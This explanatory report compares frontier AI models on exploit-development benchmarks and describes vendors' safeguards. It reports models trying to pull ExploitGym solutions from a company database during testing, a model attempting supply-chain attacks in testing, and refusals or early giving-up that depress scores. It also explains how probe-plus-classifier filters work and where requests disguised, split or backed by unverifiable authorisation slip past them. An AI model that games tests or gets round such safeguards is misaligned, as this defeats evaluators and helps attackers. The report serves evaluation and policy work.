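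Anthropic's system cards also report results from the company's own tests, including an OSS-Fuzz test that covers about 830 entry points (places where outside data enters a program) in 228 open-source projects. The model must find a flaw in fully patched software, with no hint about where to look, and exploit it as far as it can. Scores run from 0.2 for a memory-safety crash to 1.0 for taking over the program's flow of execution. The total can mislead because the test combines finding flaws with exploiting them. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 each scored above zero on about 80 per cent of targets, but Opus 5 got the top score on four and Mythos 5 on 13.

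The Firefox 147 test is closer to pure exploit development. The model receives crashes that an earlier model found in the browser, sorted into 50 categories, and gets five attempts starting from each category. It attacks Firefox's JavaScript engine without the usual sandbox, so a full score doesn't show that the model could break into someone's computer. The model must also choose which crash to pursue. If several categories lead it to the same easy flaw, that flaw could account for many of the 250 possible successes, so the total doesn't measure how many different flaws the model can exploit.

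Other tests simulate whole intrusions. The British AI Security Institute's range *The Last Ones* simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview was the first model to finish both ranges the institute had at the time, *The Last Ones* and one that simulates an industrial control system. Opus 5 later finished *The Last Ones* in eight of ten attempts.

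These ranges contain weaknesses that are common in real networks, including outdated software, configuration mistakes and reused passwords, so a model can make progress without building a new exploit. The institute also gives the model a starting point and a goal, and nobody responds when the range's monitoring detects the model. A newer range, *Doing Life*, adds antivirus software and other basic protections. No model had finished it when the institute tested an early version of Opus 5, which completed 22 of 23 steps on its best attempt.

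CyScenarioBench, from the security company Irregular, also tests planning over many stages, but its networks include monitoring that responds and simulated employees who vary in how careful they are. Irregular keeps the scenarios private so that models cannot learn them in training. Anthropic runs only nine of them, so one scenario can move a score by up to 11 percentage points. When measuring exploit development, the ranges and scenarios are best used to check whether a model can accomplish anything with an exploit once it has one.

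### How the conditions change the score

Wang and colleagues reran the ExploitGym tasks that each model had solved, this time with the standard defences on. Mythos Preview solved 45 of its 157, GPT-5.5 solved 21 of its 120, and GPT-5.4 solved three of its 54. In one task that GPT-5.4 failed on the rerun, it had first started from a five-line file that crashed only the developers' test version of V8 and progressed to running its own code. It could not do this with memory randomisation and the sandboxes back on.

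The defences also widened the gap between the two strongest models. Mythos Preview had about 1.3 times as many successes as GPT-5.5 without them and 2.1 times as many with them. Most of the difference came from V8, where Mythos Preview kept 17 of 38 exploits and GPT-5.5 kept three of 27. In the kernel, GPT-5.5 kept more, with eight of 22 compared with three of 12 for Mythos Preview.

Part of the overall drop is probably due to chance rather than the defences. A model that solves a difficult task once may fail the next time under identical conditions, and the researchers report no repeat with the defences still off. They also left out tasks the models had failed the first time, some of which the models might have solved on a second try. So 45 and 21 are good evidence that the models can beat standard defences, but a rough measure of how much protection those defences give.

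The number of attempts can affect a score as much as the model does. If a model has a 30 per cent chance of success in one run, its chance of at least one success in three runs is 1 − (1 − 0.3)³, or about 66 per cent. On the 18 bugs that Mythos Preview fully exploited in ExploitBench, it typically succeeded in two of the three runs. If that was also the average, a single run per bug would have produced about 12 exploits. Epoch AI instead charts the average share of capability flags per run, which rewards consistency.

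Jang and colleagues measured how much results vary between runs. In its original run with proofs of concept, GPT-5.4 solved 12 of the 25 Linux tasks. In five more runs it solved between 8 and 13 each time, about 10 on average, but 21 different tasks were solved at least once. An attacker who can make five attempts can therefore get more out of the model than a defender who needs an answer the first time.

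Time limits lower the strongest models' scores most. Wang and colleagues gave Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 six hours per task instead of two. Opus 4.6 levelled off at about 15 exploits within 30 minutes, while Mythos Preview kept adding exploits well past two hours and had not clearly levelled off by the end. An attacker can leave a model running overnight, so a two-hour score is a poor guide to the worst case. But more time does not help with every failure. In the kernel tests with a proof of concept, fewer than one in six failed runs used nearly all their allowed actions.

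A proof of concept saves a model a lot of work. Opus 4.6 solved 15 of the 45 kernel tasks without one and 31 with one. Supplying it isolates exploit development, which is useful for diagnosis, but withholding it makes the test closer to the situation of an attacker who has only the patch.

ExploitBench also tested models with coaching. The software running the test sends the model a message if it has gone 50 turns without submitting anything, has used three-quarters of its turns, or stops early. These messages are automatic, although The Decoder, a technology news site, described them as human hints. They helped GPT-5.5, which built primitives inside the sandbox for 22 bugs instead of 13. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to eight, but about three times as many of its runs ended early because of technical errors, so the messages may not have made it any worse at building primitives.

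With coaching, Mythos Preview got out of the sandbox on 27 bugs instead of 21, but ran its own code on 16 instead of 18. According to Cheng and colleagues, it ran its own code on 21 bugs if success either with or without coaching counts. The figures 16, 18 and 21 are all correct for the same model on the same test, so a figure is hard to use without knowing the conditions behind it.

The scaffold can have a larger effect. Given proofs of concept, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 19 of the 25 Linux kernel tasks in Anthropic's Claude Code but only ten in OpenCode, another coding agent. These are single runs, but the gap is wider than the range across GPT-5.4's five repeats. OpenCode solved one more Windows task than Claude Code, so the best scaffold may depend on the target. Attackers can try several scaffolds and use the best one, so testers who want to know what a model makes possible should do the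 same.

Safeguards can change the result completely, as when GPT-5.5 dropped to zero under OpenAI's default filters. In the few cases where the agent got started, it made an average of 4.4 requests and was still looking around when the filters stopped it. Wang and colleagues used their ordinary prompts for this test, so the result applies to someone who openly asks for an exploit. It is weak evidence about someone who disguises the request or splits it into innocent-looking parts. Anthropic switches its safeguards off for the capability tests in its system cards, so those scores measure the model without the protections most customers encounter.

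### What an exploit costs

A run of Mythos Preview on ExploitBench cost $203.93 on average. Three runs on each of the 41 bugs therefore cost about $25,000 in total, or about $1,400 for each of the 18 bugs it fully exploited. Google's reward programme offers $10,000 for the first working exploit of each of these bugs.

The average cost per exploit depends on how many times the tester tries. Suppose again that two in three runs succeeded on the bugs that Mythos Preview could exploit. The first round would have cost about $8,400 and produced 12 exploits, at $700 each. The other two rounds would have cost $16,700 and added six more, at about $2,800 each. Coaching would have been a bad investment, because it raised the average cost of a run to $298.59 and produced only 16 exploits, at about $2,300 each.

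An attacker who needs any way into V8 can try the promising flaws first and stop at the first success, instead of spreading the money evenly over 41 bugs. On one bug, Mythos Preview succeeded in all three runs, at a median cost of $43. An attacker who needs to exploit one particular flaw could spend $600 without getting a working exploit, which is roughly what happened with 23 of the 41 bugs.

Published cost averages can also leave out failed attempts. In ExploitGym, GPT-5.5's successful attempts cost $22.99 on average. But an attacker pays for the failed ones too, and the average over all 898 tasks was $34.55. All the tasks together cost about $31,000 and produced 120 exploits with the defences off, or about $259 per exploit.

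These figures cover only the cost of running the model. The researchers had already chosen the bugs, built the vulnerable software and set up the debugging tools. In ExploitBench they also supplied the grader, which gave the model feedback after each attempt on which primitives had worked. A real attacker would have to do that work or pay for it.

An attack also takes work after the exploit succeeds. Lee and Brumley leave out writing a useful payload, avoiding detection, keeping access and handling a target whose exact version is unknown. The $1,400 is therefore a reasonable estimate for one part of an attack but far too low for the whole. It may be too high for a buyer with a better scaffold, since OpenAI's own command-line tool cut the cost of a GPT-5.5 run from $51 to $10 while slightly improving the results.

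### When a low score does not mean inability

A model that refuses a task scores zero on it, just like a model that cannot do it. Turning off a vendor's filters does not remove the tendency to refuse that a model learned in training, and GPT-5.4 refused 36 of the ExploitGym tasks and GLM-5.1, a Chinese open-weight model, refused 23. GPT-5.4 succeeded on 54 tasks, so it could have reached at most 90 if it had refused none. That would not have moved it past GPT-5.5, but the possible difference is large enough that a report should count refusals separately.

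It is harder to spot when a model gives up early. Claude Opus 4.7 exploited seven ExploitGym flaws and the older Opus 4.6 exploited 15, but Opus 4.7 spent an average of 14 minutes on each task while Opus 4.6 spent 67. The records show that Opus 4.7 often stopped after concluding that a flaw was not exploitable. ExploitBench has two versions, one of which tells models to continue, and Opus 4.7 did about as well on both at building primitives inside the sandbox. Giving up early is therefore probably only part of its problem, and a tester would need to try different instructions on the ExploitGym tasks to find out how much it matters.

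Scores can also be too high. All the V8 bugs in ExploitBench are public, so their details may be in a model's training data. The random checks prevent a model from reusing an old exploit's addresses, but not its general approach. Many patches also come with a test that triggers the bug, which makes the lower tiers easy. Lee and Brumley saw models using general techniques, as a human specialist would, but they do not claim to have ruled out memorised solutions in every case.

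One of Mythos Preview's exploits is hard to explain by memorization alone. The known exploits for that bug worked only some of the time, but the model's worked almost every time. Lee had privately discussed the approach it used with someone who had written an earlier exploit, and they had dismissed it as too complicated. He knew of no public description of it.

A cleaner solution is to test models on flaws newer than their training data. Cheng and colleagues did this with SCONE-bench, which tests attacks on smart contracts, programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. They picked 12 attacks reported after 1 January 2026, the latest training cutoff of any model in the test, and added up how much each model could steal in simulation. Mythos Preview's total was $35 million. But with only 12 contracts, one or two valuable ones can decide the ranking, and Mythos Preview led largely because it was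 the only model to exploit them all.

### Who ran the test

Results published under the same benchmark name may come from different tests. For its Opus 5 system card, Anthropic used Lee and Brumley's software, but with five runs per bug instead of three, and added the coached and uncoached results together. The card reports 99 complete exploits in 410 attempts. That total includes repeated exploits of the same bug, so it is not comparable with Mythos Preview's 18 of 41 bugs.

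The card's version of ExploitGym has 869 tasks instead of 898, and each model judges whether it used the intended flaw, so too lenient a judgment would raise its score. All the models in the card took the test under the same rules, so comparing them with each other is safer than comparing them with results from the original paper.

Published accounts sometimes disagree about who ran the tests and what instructions the models had. Lee and Brumley write that Anthropic gave them free use of its models but had no part in the measurements. Cheng and colleagues write that Anthropic ran all the Claude trials and sent the results and transcripts to Lee and Brumley, who verified them. For ExploitGym, Cheng and colleagues say that all models had identical prompts, but Wang and colleagues mention an extra file of instructions for Mythos Preview. Anthropic also says it supported the development of both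 benchmarks, and ExploitGym has authors at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

None of this suggests that anyone distorted the results, and ExploitBench's automatic grader would make that hard to do. But the extra instructions could have helped Mythos Preview, and no one has published a run without them. Lee and Brumley have released the transcripts for the public models, so outsiders can check those scores, but the release doesn't include Mythos Preview's transcripts.

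## Comparing models and tiers

A vendor that blocks exploit development on one model and allows it on another assumes that the two differ in a way that matters to an attacker. A higher score supports that assumption only if both models were given the same test under the same conditions and the gap is too large to be luck. The gap also has to matter in practice. If an attacker can close it by running the weaker model a few more times, the two models belong in the same class.

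The latest scores for OpenAI's models come from several sources. The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber* gives ExploitGym results for three models. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes the ExploitBench result in OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* covers separate tests that the security company ran with OpenAI's cooperation. Scores can be compared safely only within a row of the table, because the tasks, the number of attempts or the rules differ between rows.

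| Test | Who ran it | Conditions | Full exploits or score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ExploitBench, original | Lee and Brumley; Anthropic for the Claude models | 41 V8 bugs, defences on, best of three runs | Mythos Preview 18; GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax M2.7 all 0 |
| ExploitGym, original | Wang and colleagues; Anthropic helped with Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 | 898 flaws, defences off, one two-hour attempt | Mythos Preview 157; GPT-5.5 120; GPT-5.4 54; Opus 4.6 15; Gemini 3.1 Pro 12; Opus 4.7 7; GLM-5.1 4 |
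| ExploitBench, July | Anthropic | 410 attempts per model, half of them coached | Mythos 5 132; Opus 5 99; Opus 4.8 2; Sonnet 5 0 |
| Firefox 147 | Anthropic | 250 attempts, no browser sandbox | Mythos 5 221; Opus 5 131; Opus 4.8 22 |
| OSS-Fuzz | Anthropic | About 830 entry points, no hints | Mythos 5 13; Opus 5 4; Opus 4.8 0 |
| CyScenarioBench, July | Anthropic | Nine scenarios | Mythos 5 47.0%; Opus 5 33.7%; Opus 4.8 24.4%; Sonnet 5 3.3% |
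| *Cooling Tower* range | AISI | Simulated industrial control system | Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10 attempts; no other model finished |
| FrontierCyber | Irregular | 226 challenges on real products | GPT-6 Astra 86; GPT-5.6 Sol 34 |
| CyScenarioBench, September | Irregular | Ten scenarios | GPT-6 Astra 59%; GPT-5.6 Sol 27% |
| ExploitBench, OpenAI's run | OpenAI | Five attempts per bug | GPT-6 Astra 100% |
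| ExploitGym, OpenAI's version | OpenAI | OpenAI's own implementation | GPT-6 Cyber 48.5%; GPT-6 Astra 42.4%; GPT-5.6-Cyber 32.1% |

### How much luck a score contains

Mythos Preview fully exploited 18 of ExploitBench's 41 bugs, or 44 per cent. Another 41 bugs of the same kind would probably have given a somewhat different figure. A 95% confidence interval expresses that uncertainty as a range, calculated so that about 95 in 100 such ranges would contain the true rate. With p = 18/41, n = 41 and z = 1.96, a standard formula (Wilson's) gives:

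- centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n) = 0.444
- half-width = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n) = 0.145

The true rate is therefore plausibly between 30 and 59 per cent.

The eight public models each scored 0 of 41 in the main set-up, but their true success rates could be above zero. If a model's true rate is r, its chance of failing on all 41 bugs is (1 − r)⁴¹. That chance is still 2.5 per cent when r is 8.6 per cent, so a score of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 9 per cent. This is far below 30 per cent, so luck is not a plausible explanation for the gap.

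When two models attempt the same tasks, the difference between them can be real even if their ranges overlap. On ExploitGym, Mythos Preview's 157 successes give a range of 15 to 20 per cent, and GPT-5.5's 120 give 11 to 16 per cent. Wang and colleagues report that both models solved 91 of the same tasks, which leaves 66 that only Mythos Preview solved and 29 that only GPT-5.5 solved. If the models were equally good, each of those 95 tasks would be equally likely to have been solved by either one, and a split this uneven would occur less than once in 1,000 times. Mythos Preview was therefore better on this test, though it solved only 1.3 times as many tasks.

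These calculations account only for chance variation, not for the effects of a better scaffold, extra instructions or refusals. The 41 V8 bugs weren't a random sample, so the range of 30 to 59 per cent applies to similar bugs, not to V8 bugs in general.

### Opus 5, Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8

Anthropic concluded from its July tests that Opus 5 is almost as good as Mythos 5 at identifying vulnerabilities but not as strong at exploit development. The finding on identifying vulnerabilities is based on one test, OSS-Fuzz, in which Opus 5 produced at least a crash on 79.4 per cent of targets, Mythos 5 on 80 per cent and Opus 4.8 on 38.5 per cent. Opus 5 is clearly much better at this than Opus 4.8, but its near tie with Mythos 5 is harder to interpret. The remaining targets may contain little for either model to find, in which case the test would not reveal any difference between them.

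Anthropic says the Firefox 147 test shows the same pattern, but that test doesn't measure how well a model finds bugs, because the model starts from crashes that an earlier model found. A model gets half marks for controlling one of the processor's registers, which is a step in building an exploit. Opus 5 got at least that far in 218 of 250 attempts and Mythos 5 in 225. Mythos 5 went on to a full exploit in 221 of those 225 (98 per cent), Opus 5 in 131 of 218 (60 per cent) and Opus 4.8 in 22 of 172 (13 per cent). These rates are the best evidence that Opus 5 is behind Mythos 5 at exploit development.

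SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs* traces the exploit gap to OSS-Fuzz instead, where Mythos 5 has only 13 top scores and Opus 5 has four. If the models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about one time in 20 if they had no successes in common, and about one time in 250 if Mythos 5 also exploited all four of Opus 5's targets. The gap is probably real, but a difference of nine targets is limited evidence for a policy.

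On ExploitBench, Opus 5 is much closer. One way to compare the models is to ask how many attempts an attacker would need, on average, for each full exploit:

- Mythos 5: 410 / 132, or about three
- Opus 5: 410 / 99, or about four
- Opus 4.8: 410 / 2, or 205

Needing one extra attempt is not much of an obstacle. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic pitched Opus 5 as a cheaper alternative to Fable 5, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, so four attempts with Opus 5 may cost no more than three with Fable 5.

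The models could differ more in how many bugs they can exploit than the averages show. Each model had ten attempts at each bug, so Opus 5's 99 exploits could come from as few as ten bugs and Mythos 5's 132 from as few as 14. An attacker who needs to exploit one particular flaw cares about the number of bugs, not successful attempts. However, the partial scores suggest that Opus 5 is not just exploiting a few easy bugs repeatedly. With coaching, it earned an average of 10.1 of the 16 capability flags per attempt, compared with 10.8 for Mythos 5 and 5.6 for Opus 4.8.

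The remaining results are mixed. Anthropic says Opus 5 approaches Mythos 5's performance on ExploitGym when each model has two hours per task. On CyScenarioBench, Opus 5 scores closer to Opus 4.8 than to Mythos 5, but its 13-point gap to Mythos 5 is equivalent to little more than one of the nine scenarios.

AISI judged Opus 5 about as capable as Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview of attacking a small, weakly secured company network from the inside. AISI is the only outside tester whose capability results for Opus 5 Anthropic includes. On *Doing Life*, Opus 5's best attempt went one step further than the best by either other model, but it completed fewer steps on average. On *Cooling Tower*, it completed more steps on average than Mythos 5 and fewer than Mythos Preview. With so few attempts, the order could easily change. Opus 5 succeeded in eight of ten attempts on *The Last Ones*, which is compatible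 with a true success rate anywhere from 49 to 94 per cent. A model can get through much of a cyber range without building a new exploit, so models with similar results could still differ in exploit development.

Anthropic's conclusion therefore holds up on the direction of the gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5, but not consistently on its size. Opus 5 produced 59 per cent as many full exploits as Mythos 5 on Firefox, 75 per cent on ExploitBench and 31 per cent on OSS-Fuzz. The gap between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 is far larger than the gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 on every test of full exploits except OSS-Fuzz, where both numbers are tiny. An assessor dividing these three models into two tiers should put Opus 5 with Mythos 5. Anthropic's default safeguards roughly match that division, since it gave Opus 5 protections similar to Fable 5's.

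### Why GPT-5.5 looks close on one test and far behind on another

GPT-5.5 produced about three-quarters as many exploits as Mythos Preview on ExploitGym, but none in ExploitBench's main set-up, where Mythos Preview produced 18. The two benchmarks' results differ mainly because ExploitGym's headline scores come from programs with their standard defences turned off.

ExploitGym also combines very different targets. With the defences off, Mythos Preview led GPT-5.5 by 107 to 71 on ordinary programs and by 38 to 27 on V8, but GPT-5.5 led by 22 to 12 on the Linux kernel. ExploitBench contains only V8 bugs and leaves V8's defences on. When ExploitGym was run with the defences on, Mythos Preview's lead on V8 grew to 17 to 3, much closer to the ExploitBench result.

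The scaffold explains a little more of the difference between the two tests. GPT-5.5 used OpenAI's own command-line tool in ExploitGym, and with that tool it fully exploited one ExploitBench bug. If GPT-5.5 succeeded 3/17 as often as Mythos Preview on V8, we would expect it to exploit about three of ExploitBench's 41 bugs. It would have about a 16 per cent chance of exploiting one or none, so the two tests' V8 results do not really conflict.

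In the main set-up, GPT-5.5 built primitives inside V8's sandbox for 13 bugs but got outside the sandbox on only two. Mythos Preview got outside on 21 of 35. Lee and Brumley found that models often stopped well short of the 300-turn limit, so they doubt that a larger budget alone would get the public models out of the sandbox. Last spring, Mythos Preview was far more capable than GPT-5.5 of defeating a hardened browser engine, but the evidence gives no reason to treat GPT-5.5 as the safer model for the Linux kernel.

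OpenAI's filters could have unfairly held GPT-5.5 back in one of the tests. Wang and colleagues had the filters switched off, but Lee and Brumley used the public models through their general interfaces. The filters didn't stop GPT-5.5 from building primitives on 13 bugs, but they may have interrupted some of its later work.

OpenAI also considers ExploitBench harder than ExploitGym, citing its extra defences and saying the model has less information about the flaw. The second reason is debatable for the original tests, since ExploitBench supplies the patch but no proof of concept and ExploitGym does the reverse.

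### Why Opus 4.7 scored below Opus 4.6

Opus 4.7 solved seven ExploitGym tasks, while the older Opus 4.6 solved 15. Whether the gap could be luck depends on how many tasks both models solved. If they solved none of the same tasks, equally good models would produce a gap this large about 13 per cent of the time. If Opus 4.6 solved all seven of Opus 4.7's tasks and eight more, that chance falls below 1 per cent.

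The models differ more clearly in the number of strings they captured. Opus 4.6 captured 36 and Opus 4.7 captured nine, including strings they reached through a flaw other than the intended one. This is partly because Opus 4.7 stopped early. It averaged 54 model calls per task at a cost of $3.40, compared with 286 calls and $21.76 for Opus 4.6. Anthropic also helped to run the Opus 4.6 tests but not the Opus 4.7 ones, so the set-ups may have differed.

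Giving Opus 4.7 lighter safeguards because of this result would be a mistake, since an attacker can tell a model to keep going or have a script do it. Neither model exploited anything once Wang and colleagues turned the defences back on, so there is no evidence that they differ against an ordinary, protected system. The result also shows that a vendor cannot infer a model's exploit ability from its version number. Opus 4.7 needed its own test, and so do later models such as Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. Anthropic did test Mythos 5.1, which performed much better than Opus 5.

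### OpenAI's newer models

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber, a security model built on GPT-5.6 Sol, partly to be better at developing exploits. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber beats Sol on ExploitGym. But Sol does better on ExploitBench within the standard 300 turns, and the gap narrows when both models have 600. Because the ranking reverses between the two tests, these results are poor evidence that one model is in a higher class than the other.

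The two models differ much more in what they refuse. On an OpenAI test of advanced requests, such as building exploit chains and bypassing logins, GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0 per cent and Sol 1.5 per cent. Switching off the filters around Sol raised its rate only to 2.0 per cent, because the model itself had learned to refuse. Sol's ExploitBench result shows that it can develop exploits, so its low completion rate on the OpenAI test is not a measure of its ability.

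GPT-6 Astra is a clearer advance. In Irregular's FrontierCyber test, the model receives a goal on a real product and has to find its own way in. Astra reached 86 of the 226 goals and Sol reached 34, a gap too large to be luck. Irregular's labels for expected difficulty are a weak guide to what models find difficult, since Sol solved 14 per cent of the Easy challenges, 15 per cent of the Medium ones and 17 per cent of the Hard ones. Neither model solved any of the seven challenges in the top category, Elite, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

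Astra did break out of a browser and take over a hardened operating system in OpenAI's own tests, but it had far more resources there. According to Gooding, OpenAI gave it web access and up to 64 subagents (extra copies of the model working on parts of the task). The first browser exploit took 29 hours, and Astra needed another 12 to adapt it to the official release, which had some defences the test version lacked.

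Astra's score of 100 per cent on ExploitBench combines its results from five attempts at each bug. OpenAI warns that Astra's training data may have included some of these old flaws. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned bug and instead used a different known bug that it recalled. OpenAI therefore built another test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ends, and Astra still did much better than Sol. Because Astra already has the maximum score on ExploitBench, the benchmark can no longer show whether a later model is better.

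In November, OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber, a security version of Astra. It scored 48.5 per cent on ExploitGym, well above GPT-5.6-Cyber's 32.1 per cent but only six points above Astra's 42.4 per cent. If OpenAI's version of the benchmark has about 900 tasks, like the original, luck could produce a gap of nearly five points. GPT-6 Cyber is probably better than Astra at developing exploits, but not by enough to count as a different class of model. OpenAI rates both Critical.

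GPT-6 Cyber appears further ahead in other comparisons, but some of them mainly measure refusals. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber completed 95 per cent of RemoteExploitBench, a test of attacks over a network, while Astra refused every task. The article also says that GPT-6 Cyber exploited 948 Linux kernel flaws and Sol exploited 166 in the same testing system. Sol's refusals may account for part of that difference too. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 Cyber outperformed Astra on most cybersecurity tasks even when Astra did not refuse.

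OpenAI's ExploitGym percentages from different months are not comparable. In June, CyberMaterial reported 39.5 per cent for GPT-5.5-Cyber. In August, OpenAI said the newer GPT-5.6-Cyber had scored higher than that model on a new internal version of the test. But the November figure for GPT-5.6-Cyber is 32.1 per cent, lower than GPT-5.5-Cyber's in June, most likely because the new version of the test is harder or stricter.

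The reported score for GPT-5.5 also differs from its result in the original test. Machine Heart's *How GPT‑5.5‑Cyber Beats Mythos 5 in CyberGym Benchmarks* gives 25.95 per cent for the ordinary GPT-5.5 in June, but Wang and colleagues' 120 successes amount to 13 per cent. Counting all 210 strings that GPT-5.5 captured would give 23 per cent, so OpenAI may not have required the model to use the intended flaw. OpenAI may also have used a different set-up.

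ExploitGym scores also need checking for cheating. OpenAI found that during the Hugging Face incident in July, its models had been trying to get the solutions to ExploitGym from that company's database. OpenAI said in August that the new version of ExploitGym runs in a more secure environment, with strict monitoring.

### Google's models and open-weight models

Among the eight public models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro built primitives inside V8's sandbox for the most bugs (16, compared with 13 for GPT-5.5), but it never got outside the sandbox. On ExploitGym it exploited 12 flaws, but none with the defences on. It ranks above GPT-5.5 on the early stages of exploitation and far below it on full exploits.

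The open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, did worse. GLM-5.1 built primitives for three V8 bugs. Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax M2.7 built them for none, although Kimi K2.6 did so for three with coaching. GLM-5.1 exploited four ExploitGym flaws, all in ordinary programs with the defences off. It refused some tasks, but even if it had succeeded at all of those, it would have scored far below GPT-5.5.

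A model that scores zero on 41 bugs could still have a true success rate of up to 9 per cent, which matters a great deal for open-weight models. A vendor can add safeguards to a hosted model that turns out to be more capable than expected, but it cannot take back a model that people have downloaded. A test meant to clear a model for open release therefore needs more than 41 bugs. About 370 failures in a row would bring the upper limit down to 1 per cent. All these results date from spring 2026 and do not cover later models from Google or the open-weight developers.

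### When a gap is too small to justify different treatment

Luck can produce a larger percentage gap between two models when a test has fewer tasks. With 41 bugs and success rates near 40 per cent, luck could produce a gap of about nine bugs, or 21 percentage points. With 898 tasks and success rates near 15 per cent, the gap could be about 30 tasks, or 3 percentage points. Comparing results task by task can detect smaller differences, so testers should publish which tasks each model solved as well as the totals.

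The difference between two models' scores can be too large to be chance and still too small to justify different protection. Attackers can choose the scaffold, the instructions and the number of attempts, so if a few extra attempts let the weaker model do what the stronger one does, both need the same protection. By that standard, Mythos 5's lead over Opus 5 on ExploitBench is too small to justify different protection, and Opus 5's lead over Opus 4.8 is easily large enough. The number of extra attempts that counts as "a few" should depend on price, since an attacker can afford far more attempts with a cheap model.

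Lighter restrictions on the weaker model are easier to justify when it fails at a whole stage, as GPT-5.5 usually did at the V8 sandbox, though that evidence applies only to that kind of target. When tests disagree, as they do about Opus 5, it is safer to rely on the test where the weaker model comes closest to the stronger one. If that test overestimates the weaker model, some legitimate users would be blocked unnecessarily, but underestimating the model would give attackers a working exploit builder.

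### Figures no outsider has checked

Anthropic ran all the July tests of Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 in the table. An error in its methods would tend to affect all three models, so comparisons between them are probably more reliable than the absolute scores.

OpenAI is the only source for its ExploitGym percentages, Astra's perfect ExploitBench score and the 948 kernel exploits. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* described independent verification of GPT-6 Cyber as limited so far. Mozilla rated the 81 Firefox flaws as high severity, which is outside confirmation that the model can find flaws, but not that it can exploit them. An independent team could test its ability to exploit flaws by running GPT-6 Cyber on the original ExploitGym tasks with the defences on and publishing the result for each task.

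## Restricting exploit development in generally available models

Anyone can sign up for Claude Opus 5 or Claude Fable 5, and both can build exploits when nothing stops them. Before release, their vendor, Anthropic, can leave hacking tasks out of training and teach the models to refuse them. After release, a safeguard classifier (a separate AI system that checks requests and replies) can block a request, and a weaker model can answer it instead. Anthropic can later search its records for misuse and close accounts.

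### Leaving cyber tasks out of training

Anthropic says in *Introducing Claude Opus 5* that it deliberately avoided training Opus 5 and its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on cyber tasks. Leaving out this training doesn't block anyone's work, and an attacker who gets past the safeguards can't use a skill the model doesn't have.

One objection is that exploit skill comes with general coding skill, so a vendor can't leave it out. Results from the two Opus models support this. Anthropic followed the same policy with both, but Opus 5 produced about fifty times as many full exploits on ExploitBench, and Anthropic attributes the improvement to general capability. Mythos Preview wasn't explicitly trained to write exploits either. Models also learn from public web pages, which presumably include years of published security research. Working out why a program crashes is also much the same job whether the aim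 is to fix the program or attack it.

But general ability doesn't fully explain how good a model is at developing exploits. Mythos 5 did much better than Opus 5 on the Firefox test, even though Anthropic scores them at 161.3 and 162.1 on an index that combines dozens of benchmarks, a difference well within the margin of error. Opus 5's missing cyber training may account for some of the gap on the Firefox test, though the two models could differ in many other ways. To find out, someone would have to train the same model twice, once with cyber tasks and once without.

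Anthropic has also tried to reduce models' exploit development skill directly. Bathgate reports in *‘We experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities’* that the company tried this with Opus 4.7 in April 2026, aiming to lower its cyber abilities in particular. Opus 4.7 later exploited fewer ExploitGym flaws than Opus 4.6, but it often gave up early, so it may have kept more of the skill than its score suggests.

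The objection is mostly right. Leaving out cyber tasks probably leaves a model somewhat less capable than it would otherwise be, but it can't hold the model at a fixed level. Anthropic responded by giving Opus 5 stronger classifiers than Opus 4.8 had.

### Training the model to refuse

A vendor can also train a model to decline certain requests itself, without needing a second system alongside it. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol still refused almost every advanced cyber request after OpenAI switched off the filters around it.

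Refusal training was less effective in an earlier Claude model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes an automated attacker that tries to get models to carry out short offensive tasks. Opus 4.6, which has no classifier that blocks cyber requests, completed most of the tasks.

A model also has no way to check who is asking. A penetration tester, hired by a company to break into its systems, may make the same request as a criminal, and anyone can claim to have permission. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more likely than the older Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation it couldn't verify.

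Another reason Anthropic doesn't rely on refusals is that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model. If Anthropic trained that model to refuse all exploit work, it would also refuse the defenders who use Mythos 5. A classifier is separate from the model, so Anthropic can switch it off for particular customers. OpenAI has instead trained separate security versions of Sol and GPT-6 Astra. This takes extra training but lets the public models refuse exploit work on their own.

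### One request through Fable 5

Suppose a Fable 5 user uploads the source code of Cardbox, the invented card-printing program, and a file that crashes it. The user asks Fable 5 to change the file so that it makes Cardbox run a program of the user's choice.

A probe screens all of Fable 5's traffic by examining the model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes each message. If the probe finds nothing suspicious, Fable 5 answers as usual. This request looks like exploit development, so the probe passes the conversation to a language model that Anthropic trained to recognise harmful cyber exchanges. That model decides whether to block the conversation, based on its content and the probe's result.

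Anthropic trained the second system on examples of prohibited exchanges and on attacks that its automated testers had generated. It gave extra weight to long agent tasks because they make widespread abuse possible. The two-stage design presumably saves money, because the larger system checks only what the probe flags. But a harmful request that the probe misses never reaches the second system.

Here the classifier blocks Fable 5 from answering. In the web, desktop and mobile apps, the request then goes automatically to Opus 4.8, and the user sees which model handled it. OffSeq's *Fable 5 is unusable at this point* reproduces a user's complaint that quotes the start of the notice: "This model has measures that flagged something in this session". The notice also says that harmless use can be flagged.

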